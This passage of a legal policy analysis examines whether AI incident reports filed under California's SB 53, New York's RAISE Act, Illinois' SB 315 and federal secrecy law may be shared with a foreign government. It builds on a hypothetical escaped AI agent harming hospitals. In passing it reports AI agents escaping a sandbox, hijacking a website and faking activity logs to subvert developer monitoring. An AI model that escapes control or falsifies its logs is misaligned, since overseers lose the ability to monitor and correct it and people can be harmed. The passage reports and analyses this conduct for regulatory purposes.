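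KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains the result partly by an exclusion for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statutory exclusion is narrower. It covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. Outside investigators reported in late August, after the hearing, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like subverting the developer's monitoring. The Office could still defensibly answer that faked logs did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the case was closer than the official's short statement suggests.

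Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and considers that incident outside SB 53 too. If so, California had no mandatory report to share with Germany, whatever its confidentiality rules. OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

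A company must report a qualifying incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs to contain only the four items described earlier, such as the date and a short description. The company may amend the report if it learns more but doesn't have to, whereas the EU's code of practice calls for an update at least every four weeks. Section 22757.13 requires the Office to review the reports but gives it no express power to demand logs or an explanation of the cause. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

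Such a short report is easier to share because it need not contain trade secrets, but it may also be too short to include the technical signs that Belmar's hospitals would need to find an intruder. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) argues that California will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi also expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

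### Does the list exclude everyone else?

Under subdivision (e) of the section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the Attorney General or the Office "may transmit" incident reports to the four recipients. When transmitting them, officials must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

Officials have to weigh these risks, but they can still send the report if they decide that the danger matters more than, for example, a company's trade secrets. The subdivision doesn't require the company's consent or a promise of confidentiality from the recipient, and it doesn't restrict what the recipient does next. Nothing in SB 53 would stop the federal government from forwarding a California report to Belmar immediately, although federal secrecy law might. But the word "may" also lets the Office choose not to send the report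 to Washington at all.

A lawyer who wanted to stop a direct transfer to Belmar would start with the maxim of interpretation that naming some things excludes the rest. The list doesn't begin with "including" or "such as", although the drafters used "including" in the rule on urgent incidents a few lines earlier. The list also names the Governor, whose own emergency office could presumably have told him anyway, and naming him makes more sense if the Legislature was trying to write a complete list. The lawyer could also point out that a state agency has only the powers the law gives it.

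The opposing lawyer would point out that the subdivision doesn't say "may *only* transmit". A provision that permits sharing normally lifts a duty of secrecy, but there is no general duty to lift here, so the list may just reassure officials that these transfers are proper. The list also omits cities and counties. California's records law has long distinguished state agencies from local ones, as DMHC's *California Public Records Act* (2004), an older copy of that law, shows. If the Office could send reports only to the listed recipients, it couldn't send Los Angeles a report about a danger to the city's waterworks. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature's findings include enabling the government to "respond effectively".

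For a full report, the argument for exclusion seems stronger. The omission of cities looks like an oversight, but the omission of foreign governments makes sense because the federal government usually conducts foreign relations, and it is on the list. The law's whistleblower protection also doesn't cover an employee who tells a foreign regulator. It bars a developer from stopping employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting serious dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues.

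A sanitised warning is easier to justify, because subdivision (e) concerns "reports" and an official who writes two new sentences about a hazard is not transmitting a report. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, protects "information and data". The official still needs a power to send the warning, and the most likely sender is the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of the Office. Cal OES's page for filing reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, appears under the centre's name. *AB 979* (2025), a California bill about the centre, summarises its existing job as coordinating information sharing with specified entities, "including local, state, and federal agencies".

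The examples again include no foreign agencies. But the centre could warn a federal cybersecurity agency, which has foreign counterparts, or publish an alert that anyone in Belmar could read. SB 53 doesn't forbid either step. The Office's page covers how companies file reports but not where those reports may go afterwards.

The Attorney General may also hold information that did not come from an incident report. The current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Evidence gathered in an investigation is not a "report of a critical safety incident", so the list in subdivision (e) doesn't govern it, and the ordinary rules on investigative files apply.

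### An exemption that a careless disclosure could waive

Subdivision (f) exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the law that gives the public a right to see government documents. The subdivision doesn't order officials to keep the reports secret, and it sets no penalty for disclosing them. Under the older wording of the records law, preserved in VictimLaw's *Cal Gov Code § 6254* (2018), an exemption means that the law "does not require the disclosure" of the listed records.

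California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any new limit on public access. SB 53's justification is that some information in these reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident "if disclosed to the public". The justification doesn't mention trade secrets. A confidential message to Belmar's health ministry is not disclosure to the public in the ordinary sense, and it might well improve the response.

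Other law still protects trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that a government may owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. The Office's page says that developers can "confidentially submit" their reports, which a company could argue is such a promise. The argument would matter most if the company had volunteered far more than the four required items.

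A more immediate danger for the Office is that sharing a report could end the report's exemption from public disclosure. Under section 7921.505 of the Government Code, an agency that discloses an exempt record to "a member of the public" waives a long list of exemptions, including those in "other similar provisions of law". SB 53's exemption is probably similar enough to be covered. If the exemption were waived, the Office could have to give the report to any journalist or competitor who asked.

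The Public Records Act defines a member of the public as any person other than an official of a federal, state or local agency acting in that role. That exception doesn't cover foreign officials, so on its face the definition includes a clerk in Belmar's health ministry.

However, disclosure to "a governmental agency" is not a waiver if the agency agrees to treat the material as confidential. Only people whom the head of the agency has authorised in writing may obtain the information, and the agency may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law.

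The Act doesn't limit "governmental agency" to American bodies, and the phrase is broader than "state agency" and "local agency", which the Act defines. The definition of the public already excludes officials of federal, state and local agencies, so disclosing a record to them wouldn't cause a waiver even without the exception for governmental agencies. That exception would therefore add very little unless it covered other agencies, most obviously foreign ones.

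The main objection to the reading that includes foreign agencies is the condition about "existing law". That presumably means the law of California and the United States, which a ministry in Belmar doesn't have to obey at home. The Legislature may also have added the exception out of caution, without noticing the overlap. The reading is still the better one, but an official who relied on it would risk losing the exemption because the drafting is untidy.

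Before sending a report, the Office should get a signed promise from Belmar that names the people who may see it. The EU requires a confidentiality arrangement for sharing confidential information with a foreign regulator. In California, such an arrangement would protect the exemption, but the Office would still lack the power to share the report. Sending a separate warning instead avoids most of the difficulty, because disclosing the warning shouldn't waive the exemption for a report that the Office has kept.

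### The stricter rule for internal use

Large developers also send the Office summaries, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These might describe the chance that a model used inside the company would evade oversight. The Office must "take all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the summaries from unauthorised access.

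That rule is close to a duty of secrecy, although it sets no penalty. Subdivision (e) also does not include the summaries, so officials have no express permission to send them even to the federal government.

| Document | Exempt under subdivision (f)? | May officials send it to the four recipients? | Further limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report filed with the Office | Yes | Yes | None |
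| Summary of risks from internal use | Yes | No express permission | Need to know |
| Whistleblower's report | Yes | Yes | None |
| Urgent disclosure to another authority, such as the police | Only if the company also files it with the Office | Subdivision (e) doesn't apply to that authority | The authority's own rules |

The wording of the need-to-know rule creates a problem for laboratory escapes. The rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and an incident report has to state whether the incident involved internal use. Read literally, this stricter rule would apply to incident reports about a company's own use of its models, which could include many escapes.

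The better reading is that the provision covers only the summaries, because it appears in the subdivision about them, and because subdivision (e) allows officials to transmit incident reports and makes no exception for those about internal use. But a nervous official could easily read the provision literally and keep the report within the Office.

### Could a company have to tell Belmar itself?

If a company discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours and "as required by law". It must choose "an authority" suited to the kind of incident, such as a police force or safety agency with jurisdiction.

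Suppose the escaped agent is about to shut down ventilators in Belmar. Belmar's police or health ministry have jurisdiction over the hospitals and can protect the patients, which the San Francisco police can't do. The drafters referred to "the federal government" and "state agencies" when they listed who may receive reports from the Office, but here they wrote only "an authority", a term that fits a Belmar agency.

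There are good reasons to doubt that legislators meant to require companies to report to foreign authorities. A summary of the bill by the California Legislature describes the duty as reporting to "law enforcement" and doesn't mention foreign recipients. American courts also tend to assume that legislatures have domestic matters in mind. In *Small v. United States* (2005), for example, the Supreme Court read a federal gun law's reference to a conviction "in any court" as excluding foreign courts. And the words "as required by law" may limit the duty to authorities that another law already requires the company to tell.

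The company also needs to tell only one appropriate authority. Calling the FBI would probably be enough, since the FBI can investigate the company's computers and contact Belmar. A prosecutor would have difficulty arguing that this choice broke the law. If the company called Belmar instead, it could reasonably argue that it had complied, and SB 53 doesn't forbid the call. The company would be wise to make both calls and then file the ordinary report with the Office.

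An urgent disclosure may have less protection than an ordinary report. Subdivision (f) exempts incident reports submitted to the Office, so a disclosure to a police department would have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for investigative records. Subdivision (e) does not cover the police department as a sender either, so the department would decide under its own powers whether to contact foreign police.

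### The annual report and the federal substitute

From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, and anything that other laws bar the Office from disclosing. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, lists the due date as 1 January each year.

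A foreign government could learn from the annual report whether incidents are becoming more common, but the report would come too late to serve as a warning. An incident that the Office reviews in February may not appear until the following January. The totals may also be tiny. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee doubted that any frontier company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the Office reviews only one incident in a year, it will struggle to anonymise that incident because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

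California could also stop receiving some reports. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The substitute doesn't have to require companies to send reports to California. A company that declares to the Office that it intends to use the substitute complies with California's reporting duty by meeting the federal standards. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that opts in.

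Unless the federal rule provided for copies to the Office, the Office would have no report to share, and its annual report could omit the incident. Whether Belmar learned of it would depend on federal secrecy law. That might help Belmar, because federal agencies have foreign counterparts and the Office has few, or hurt it, because a federal agency can classify information. Reports that California had already received would keep their state exemption.

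SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. So if a defence contract forbade a company to disclose failures of a military model, the company might not have to report them to the state.

### How far a state may deal with foreign governments

Adding foreign governments to subdivision (e) wouldn't remove every obstacle to sharing reports with them. The US Constitution forbids a state to enter into any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" and requires Congress's consent for an agreement with a foreign power. Under the foreign affairs doctrine, courts also set aside state laws that conflict with an express federal foreign policy. Even without such a policy, courts can set aside a state law that intrudes on foreign affairs and doesn't address a traditional state responsibility.

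A lawsuit over California's carbon market tested these limits. The state caps greenhouse gas emissions and makes companies surrender a permit for each tonne they emit. In 2014 it linked its market with Quebec's, so companies could use permits from either place. The federal government sued in October 2019, two years after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. It argued that California was conducting its own foreign policy.

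The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for California in July 2020 (*Memorandum and Order*, 2020). In March it had rejected the claims under the treaty and compact clauses, noting that each side was effectively free to withdraw at any time. In July it found no clear federal policy that the carbon market contradicted. It reasoned that an intention to negotiate a better climate deal was a strategy, and that a state law is preempted only if it conflicts with an actual policy expressed in a treaty, a statute or executive action.

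The judge held that creating an international carbon market went beyond a traditional state responsibility, even though the market reduced costs for Californian businesses. But the federal government also had to prove that the market had more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs, and it had no concrete evidence that the market had weakened the President's ability to negotiate.

The judge contrasted this with a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000. Japan and the European Union had complained about that law to the World Trade Organization, and the executive branch had consistently said that the law was obstructing its diplomacy.

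Under this reasoning, a single warning from California to Belmar should survive a legal challenge. It isn't an agreement, and protecting people from a dangerous product made in the state resembles ordinary public safety work. A challenger could reply that the warning is meant to protect people in Belmar, which is not a traditional job for California. But they would also have to show a real effect on American foreign policy, and an email about backup software is unlikely to have one.

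A standing arrangement for sharing reports would be more open to constitutional challenge. The waiver rule encourages the Office to obtain a promise of confidentiality, and a reciprocal promise could look like an agreement with a foreign power. According to Harvard Law School's *California's Cap and Trade Agreement with Quebec Surviving Constitutional Scrutiny*, most experts believe that courts should judge such agreements by the functional test they use for agreements between US states. The test is whether an agreement increases the states' power at the expense of the federal government. A short document should pass if it creates no joint body, obliges neither side to send anything and lets either side withdraw at will.

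The Quebec ruling is a less certain guide to an arrangement with a national government. It came from a district judge, whose decision doesn't bind other courts. He relied partly on the fact that Quebec is a province, and the more than 400 agreements he cited were also between US states and Canadian provinces.

Who receives a report also matters. If the President declared that AI incidents may be raised with China only through the federal channel announced in September 2026, a California official who wrote directly to a Chinese ministry would be contradicting an express federal policy, whereas the Quebec case involved no such policy.

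## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315: variations on the California clause

New York's RAISE Act lets a state office send incident reports to "other governmental entities", an undefined phrase that could include a foreign ministry. Illinois' SB 315 repeats California's list of recipients almost word for word. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so one event could produce reports in all three states.

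Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it the next year, largely to align it with California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the 2025 text, which named other recipients, so older summaries of the Act can be misleading.

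### A faster report, to a financial regulator

Under the amended text, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Act doesn't expressly settle which moment counts if they fall on different days. Counting from the earlier moment is the safer reading, since a developer could otherwise gain time by delaying its determination.

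New York requires the same four items in a report as California and also makes corrections optional. An early report is more useful to Belmar's hospitals but more likely to be wrong. An official who forwards a report on the third day may be passing on only a suspicion, and any warning based on it should make that clear.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office and must give it a statement naming three contacts. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the main contact to receive inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". The office publishes a list of the developers without the contact details, but that section does not forbid it to share a contact's telephone number with Belmar's health ministry.

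New York also closes a gap in California's rule on federal substitutes. A developer that chooses to follow a federal reporting standard must send the New York office a copy of each report at the same time as it files with the federal authority, so New York still has a report it can share.

### Is a foreign ministry a "governmental entity"?

The office "may transmit reports of critical safety incidents", along with summaries of the risks from internal use, "to other governmental entities at their discretion". It must consider sending them, where appropriate, to the state's Attorney General, the only recipient the clause names. California's clause doesn't cover the summaries.

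A federal agency, a city and another state's emergency office all seem to qualify as governmental entities. A foreign ministry's status is less clear, because the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) does not define the term.

In ordinary English, a foreign ministry is a governmental entity. The drafting history also supports this reading, because legislators copied much of California's law but replaced its list of recipients with broader wording. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists wider access to incident reports among the Act's improvements on California's law, although this may only mean access for American agencies. The clause also suggests factors for the office to consider, such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies, all of which could favour telling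 Belmar.

A lawyer for the developer could answer that state legislatures usually have domestic bodies in mind. New York's public-records statute, the Freedom of Information Law, uses "governmental entity" in its definition of an agency to mean a body performing a function for the state or its municipalities. The RAISE Act exempts transmitted reports from that statute. This exemption matters most when a New York agency receives the report, because the statute doesn't bind Belmar's ministry or the FBI.

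The lawyer could also point to New York's Insurance Law. The New York State Senate's *Cooperation with other regulatory agencies* (2023) lets the head of the department share trade secrets with "local, state, federal, and international regulatory agencies". Legislators could have used those words if they had wanted the AI office to write to foreign governments. But the same reasoning would exclude federal agencies, which the RAISE Act doesn't mention either, and hardly anyone would accept that.

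The broader reading seems somewhat better, though an official couldn't be confident that a court would adopt it. Even on that reading, an international organisation such as the OECD fits the phrase less well than a ministry does, and a private hospital or the maker of the backup software doesn't fit it at all. The office would need some other power to warn them.

### From "strongly consider" to "may consider"

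California officials must "strongly consider" four risks, including those to trade secrets and national security, while New York's office "may consider, at its discretion" the same four.

A developer in California could therefore complain that officials skipped a step the law required, while a developer in New York would have to show that the decision was arbitrary or broke some other rule. New York officials can send an urgent report before they consider trade secrets.

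The difference may be small in most cases, because a short memo might satisfy California's wording and a report with only four items gives officials little to weigh. It matters more when the recipient is hostile. A careful office would consider national security before sending details of an unpatched flaw abroad, and would ask the recipient to promise confidentiality, but New York's clause doesn't require either step.

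### The exemption and the duty on staff

Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. In *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* (1986), the state's highest court said that the law's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to.

The exemption also continues after the office sends a report to another governmental entity. If Belmar's ministry qualifies as one, New York avoids the waiver problem that could end California's exemption. But New York can't control the copy in Belmar, where a journalist could request it under Belmar's law.

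A separate statute does impose a secrecy duty on the office's staff. Under the New York State Senate's *Code of ethics* (2016), state employees should not disclose confidential information they acquire in their official duties. An employee who knowingly and intentionally discloses it faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and the state can also suspend or dismiss them.

An employee who sends a report because the office has decided to transmit it under the RAISE Act shouldn't be in breach, since the Act authorises the disclosure. But the Act doesn't define "governmental entities", and if a court later held that the phrase excluded foreign ministries, the employee would have disclosed the report without that authority. They could answer that they believed the transfer was lawful, or that the report contained nothing confidential, but few people would want to risk their job on these defences.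 Employees would face much less risk if they sent a sanitised warning instead.

The department's bank examiners work under a stricter rule. The Banking Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Examinations; right of inspection; penalties for refusing to permit examination*, makes reports of examinations and investigations confidential and allows publication only if the head of the department finds that it serves justice and the public. An AI developer's incident report shouldn't fall under this rule, because the rule concerns examinations under the Banking Law and the RAISE Act belongs to the General Business Law. But if the escaped agent also broke into a New York bank, the department might hold both the developer's report and an examiner's file on the same event, and staff would have to keep the two apart when writing to Belmar.

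### Could the department's foreign agreements help?

The Department of Financial Services already exchanges confidential information with foreign regulators. According to PwC Legal's *Bridging the Atlantic on Stablecoins* (2026), it concluded a memorandum of understanding with the European Central Bank in 2021, and another with the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, took effect on 13 May 2026. The department also began exchanging senior staff with the Bank of England in 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New York Department of Financial Services and Bank of England signed* (2025).

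These arrangements don't provide for sharing AI incident reports. The 2026 memorandum covers stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. According to the department's announcement, reposted in Glenbrook's *New York State Department of Financial Services and European Banking Authority Sign*, it applies only to supervised firms' stablecoin activities. The European Central Bank's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) is based on the bank's supervisory tasks under EU law, and the staff exchange concerns payments and digital assets.

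The Insurance Law's provision for sharing information with foreign regulators doesn't cover AI reports either, because it exists to help the department carry out its insurance duties, but it is a good model. The foreign regulator must agree to keep the material confidential and confirm in writing that it has the legal authority to do so, and sharing doesn't waive any privilege. The department must also protect confidential material it receives from abroad.

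The RAISE Act has no equivalent of that last rule, and this gap could discourage foreign governments from sending reports to New York. Its exemption covers only reports submitted to the New York office under the act's own reporting section. A file from the EU's AI Office would not be submitted under that section, so it would need a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. Otherwise the New York office is a promising recipient for European reports. It makes binding rules and imposes penalties, so it fits the EU AI Act's term "regulatory authority" better than the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does. The European Banking Authority was also willing to deal with a state regulator. The two sides would still need a confidentiality arrangement that covered AI.

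### What the office could do by regulation

The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) authorises the office to adopt rules that implement the Act. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including ones on "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". "Sharing plans" could mean either plans for sharing information or developers sharing their plans with the office. On either reading, the sentence is about what developers must report or publish, so it doesn't directly empower the office to write to Belmar.

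The general power to implement the Act is more useful. The office could adopt a rule defining "governmental entity" to include foreign agencies that promise confidentiality, which would reassure the employee worried about a $10,000 penalty. It could also require developers to attach a short summary that officials may share. Or it could require them to publish protective steps after an incident, which would reach Belmar without anyone having to decide who counts as a governmental entity.

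A court could strike down a rule that exceeded the agency's authority. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court annulled a health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A rule that defines an unclear phrase is easier to defend than one that creates a new system for international exchange. A standing agreement with a foreign government would also have to respect the constitutional limits on state diplomacy.

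### Illinois keeps the California list

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), a notice from an association of Illinois counties. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. They must do so within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Act gives no alternative starting point for the 72 hours, so it avoids the ambiguity in New York's law.

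Either authority may transmit reports to the same four kinds of recipient as in California, and must "strongly consider" the same risks. SB 315 doesn't mention foreign governments, international bodies or confidentiality arrangements. The arguments about whether California's list is exclusive therefore apply here too. A further argument is that Illinois kept California's wording when it could have followed New York's broader clause, adopted more than three months before Pritzker signed SB 315.

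SB 315 exempts incident reports from Illinois' Freedom of Information Act and sets no penalty for officials who disclose them. The state's list of exemptions shows that an exemption is different from a ban on disclosure. It describes some business information under the state's paint-recycling law as "prohibited from disclosure", but AI incident reports as "exempt from disclosure". As in California, a stricter need-to-know rule applies to reports about internal use.

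Illinois also gives employees more protection if they contact a foreign government. SB 315 amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law, without specifying who must receive the disclosure. An employee who told Belmar's ministry that the company had hidden a reportable death could therefore claim protection, which California's AI law wouldn't provide.

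### One death in Belmar, three reports

Suppose a Californian company's agent escapes through the backup software in 2027, and the model also operates in New York and Illinois. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the company learns enough to reasonably believe that the agent has caused a patient's death in Belmar. It confirms this at 9 a.m. on Friday. The death makes the escape a critical safety incident in all three states.

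| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the company's report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 20 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Who may then receive the full report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
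| May officials send it to Belmar's health ministry? | Probably not | Arguably yes | Probably not |
| May they send a sanitised warning? | Not forbidden, but they need a power to send it | Yes, if the ministry is a governmental entity; otherwise as in California | Not forbidden, but they need a power to send it |

California's date applies if the company "discovers" the incident when it confirms the cause. If the company discovered it on Monday, the deadline would be 16 March. If other patients were in imminent danger, the 24-hour duty to tell an appropriate authority would apply in all three states, and one call to the FBI might satisfy it.

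The restrictions in California and Illinois don't apply to New York's copy of the report. New York's office could send its copy to Belmar on 4 March if it accepted the broader reading of New York's clause, or to California's Office of Emergency Services if it didn't. California's officials could then start preparing a warning up to 16 days before the company had to file in California.

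## United States federal law: secrecy statutes and a reporting system still being designed

An incident report filed with California would normally reach a foreign government through a federal agency, because federal agencies have foreign counterparts and the state's emergency office does not. SB 53 sets no penalty for a California official who discloses a report, but once a federal agency has the report, a federal employee who discloses it can go to prison unless another law authorises the disclosure.

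These secrecy rules come from statutes on tax returns, pesticides and cyberattacks on infrastructure, which Congress did not write with AI in mind. Officials will have to work with them while the White House designs a reporting process and Congress debates three bills.

### Whom the Trade Secrets Act binds, and what it covers

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*), covers officers and employees of the United States and a few others, such as private-sector staff assigned to an agency under one exchange programme. It does not cover state officials or the reporting company. Most contractors also seem to fall outside it, though their contracts usually bind them to secrecy.

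Suppose the company in the Arden case is American, and California has forwarded its incident report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles civilian cyber defence. An analyst there wants to email the report to Belmar's health ministry. The Act, as published in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers anything the analyst learns "in the course of his employment or official duties", so it doesn't matter that the company first filed the report with a state.

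The information must concern a firm's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", or certain financial details. The list is odd because Congress created it in 1948 by merging three older provisions on commerce, customs duties and income tax. Taken literally, "operations" could cover nearly everything in an incident report, even the fact that an AI agent escaped.

The Act has no exception for recipients who promise confidentiality. It forbids employees from making protected information known "in any manner or to any extent", so both a private email to a ministry and a press release count as disclosures.

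A convicted employee faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must be removed from their job. According to an archived Department of Justice manual, *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the information was confidential, meaning that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade its disclosure. An agency can therefore protect its staff considerably by writing down what they may tell foreign governments. Prosecutions are rare, and a lawsuit by the company is more likely.

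The two-sentence warning about backup software probably doesn't break the Act, because it reveals nothing about how the AI company works. It does reveal a flaw in another firm's product, but CISA regularly publishes warnings about commercial software, and Congress has given it functions that support this. To send the full report, however, the analyst would need to find a law that authorises sending it.

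### Which laws supply the authority

The Supreme Court explained the words "authorized by law" in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler held defence contracts, so it had to give the government reports on its employment of women and minorities. When outsiders asked to see the reports, the Defense Department's supply agency decided to release them under Labor Department regulations that favoured disclosure. Chrysler sued to stop the release.

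The Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if it meets three conditions. The regulation must affect people's rights and obligations, which excludes interpretive rules and internal administrative rules. Congress must have granted the agency a power that a court could reasonably read as covering rules of this kind. The agency must also have followed the required procedure, which usually means publishing a draft and inviting comments. The Labor Department's regulations failed because the laws behind them had too little to do with releasing company data and the department had not invited public comments.

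*Chrysler* concerned regulations, so the answers below about treaties and other agreements are inferences from the rest of American law.

| Source of authority | Would it permit disclosure of a trade secret to Belmar? |
|---|---|
| A statute that lets an agency share company secrets with foreign governments, as the federal medicines law does | Yes, within the statute's limits |
| A regulation | Yes, if it meets the conditions in *Chrysler* |
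| A ratified treaty that operates directly as domestic law | Probably, since the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land |
| A ratified treaty that needs implementing legislation | Probably not until Congress passes that legislation |
| An agreement that the President makes without Congress | Doubtful, unless a statute supports it |
| A political commitment, such as a joint statement | No |

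The last row matters for the US–China incident channel. If the channel is based only on an announcement, it gives American officials a contact but does not authorize them to disclose trade secrets to that contact.

Government lawyers can also argue that the President's constitutional powers over foreign affairs and national security are themselves law. The executive branch has long claimed that these powers allow him to share information despite statutory secrecy rules. In an emergency that argument would probably prevail inside the government, but it is little use to a CISA analyst who wants to send a routine email quickly.

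The Court also held in *Chrysler* that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a judge to set aside an agency's decision to disclose on the ground that it violates the Act. When a member of the public requests a company's records, a 1987 executive order generally requires the agency to notify the company before releasing them, which gives it time to go to court. That order doesn't cover a confidential message to a foreign ministry, so the company might learn of the message only after it was sent, when an injunction could no longer prevent the disclosure.

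As in the EU, officials can avoid much of this by asking the company for permission to share the report. A developer whose AI agent is operating out of control in foreign hospitals has its own reasons to agree.

### Public requests and broken promises

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for stores' food-stamp sales data, the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. An AI company's explanation of how its safeguards failed should easily meet both conditions if the company sends it through a confidential federal portal.

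Like the state exemptions, the commercial exemption lets an agency refuse a request but doesn't require it to, as *Chrysler* established. The Trade Secrets Act makes the refusal compulsory. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Act covers at least everything within the commercial exemption. An agency therefore can't choose to release such information, whether to a journalist or to Belmar, unless another law authorises the release.

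FOIA is open to foreigners, so Belmar's ministry could file an ordinary request. But in 2002 Congress barred the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies from releasing records under FOIA to foreign governments. These agencies can still share information with foreign governments through other channels, and they routinely do.

A lawful disclosure can still cost the government money. In the pesticide case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated the company's trade secrets as property, which the Constitution forbids the government to take without compensation. The Court then grouped Monsanto's safety data by the date the company had sent it to the Environmental Protection Agency.

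From October 1972 to September 1978, the pesticide law expressly promised confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required payment. After the law was amended in 1978, companies knew in advance that the agency could publish their safety data. Monsanto still submitted data because it wanted to sell pesticides, so it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and no claim. It also had no claim for data submitted before October 1972, because the law then made no express promise of confidentiality and the Court refused to treat the Trade Secrets Act as one.

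Even when a taking occurred, the remedy was normally money, so Monsanto couldn't block the disclosure if it could sue for compensation later. An official with legal authority to warn Belmar therefore shouldn't have to wait while lawyers work out how much the secret is worth.

The dates in *Monsanto* matter to anyone designing an AI reporting system. If the form states from the first day that officials may share reports with foreign governments under a duty of confidence, a company that files one will struggle to claim surprise. The company will have a much better case if the government promises absolute secrecy and then changes its mind during a crisis. Sending the report in confidence also reduces the damage, since a trade secret loses its protection when it reaches people who have no duty to guard it. Congress addressed this concern in the 1978 amendments, which opened pesticide safety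 data to the public but tried to keep it from foreign and multinational pesticide producers.

### What cybersecurity law allows

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the closest Congress has come to enacting a general incident-reporting law. It will require organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

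Companies have no obligation to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026.

The law would also miss many AI incidents because it focuses on the victims of cyberattacks. An American hospital that the runaway agent broke into might have to report, but the agent's developer might not. The developer could also count as a victim if the agent compromised the developer's own network, though its lawyers may argue otherwise.

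CIRCIA treats reports and warnings separately. Federal agencies may receive and use the reported information only for listed purposes, which include responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm. The law doesn't name foreign governments as recipients of the reports. But CISA must review each report quickly and, where there is a continuing threat, send anonymised threat indicators and defensive measures to "appropriate stakeholders", a phrase that isn't limited to Americans. The Homeland Security Act also makes it one of CISA's functions to work with international partners on threat indicators and defensive measures. The analyst therefore has a reasonable basis for sending Belmar an anonymised warning, but a weak one for attaching the report.

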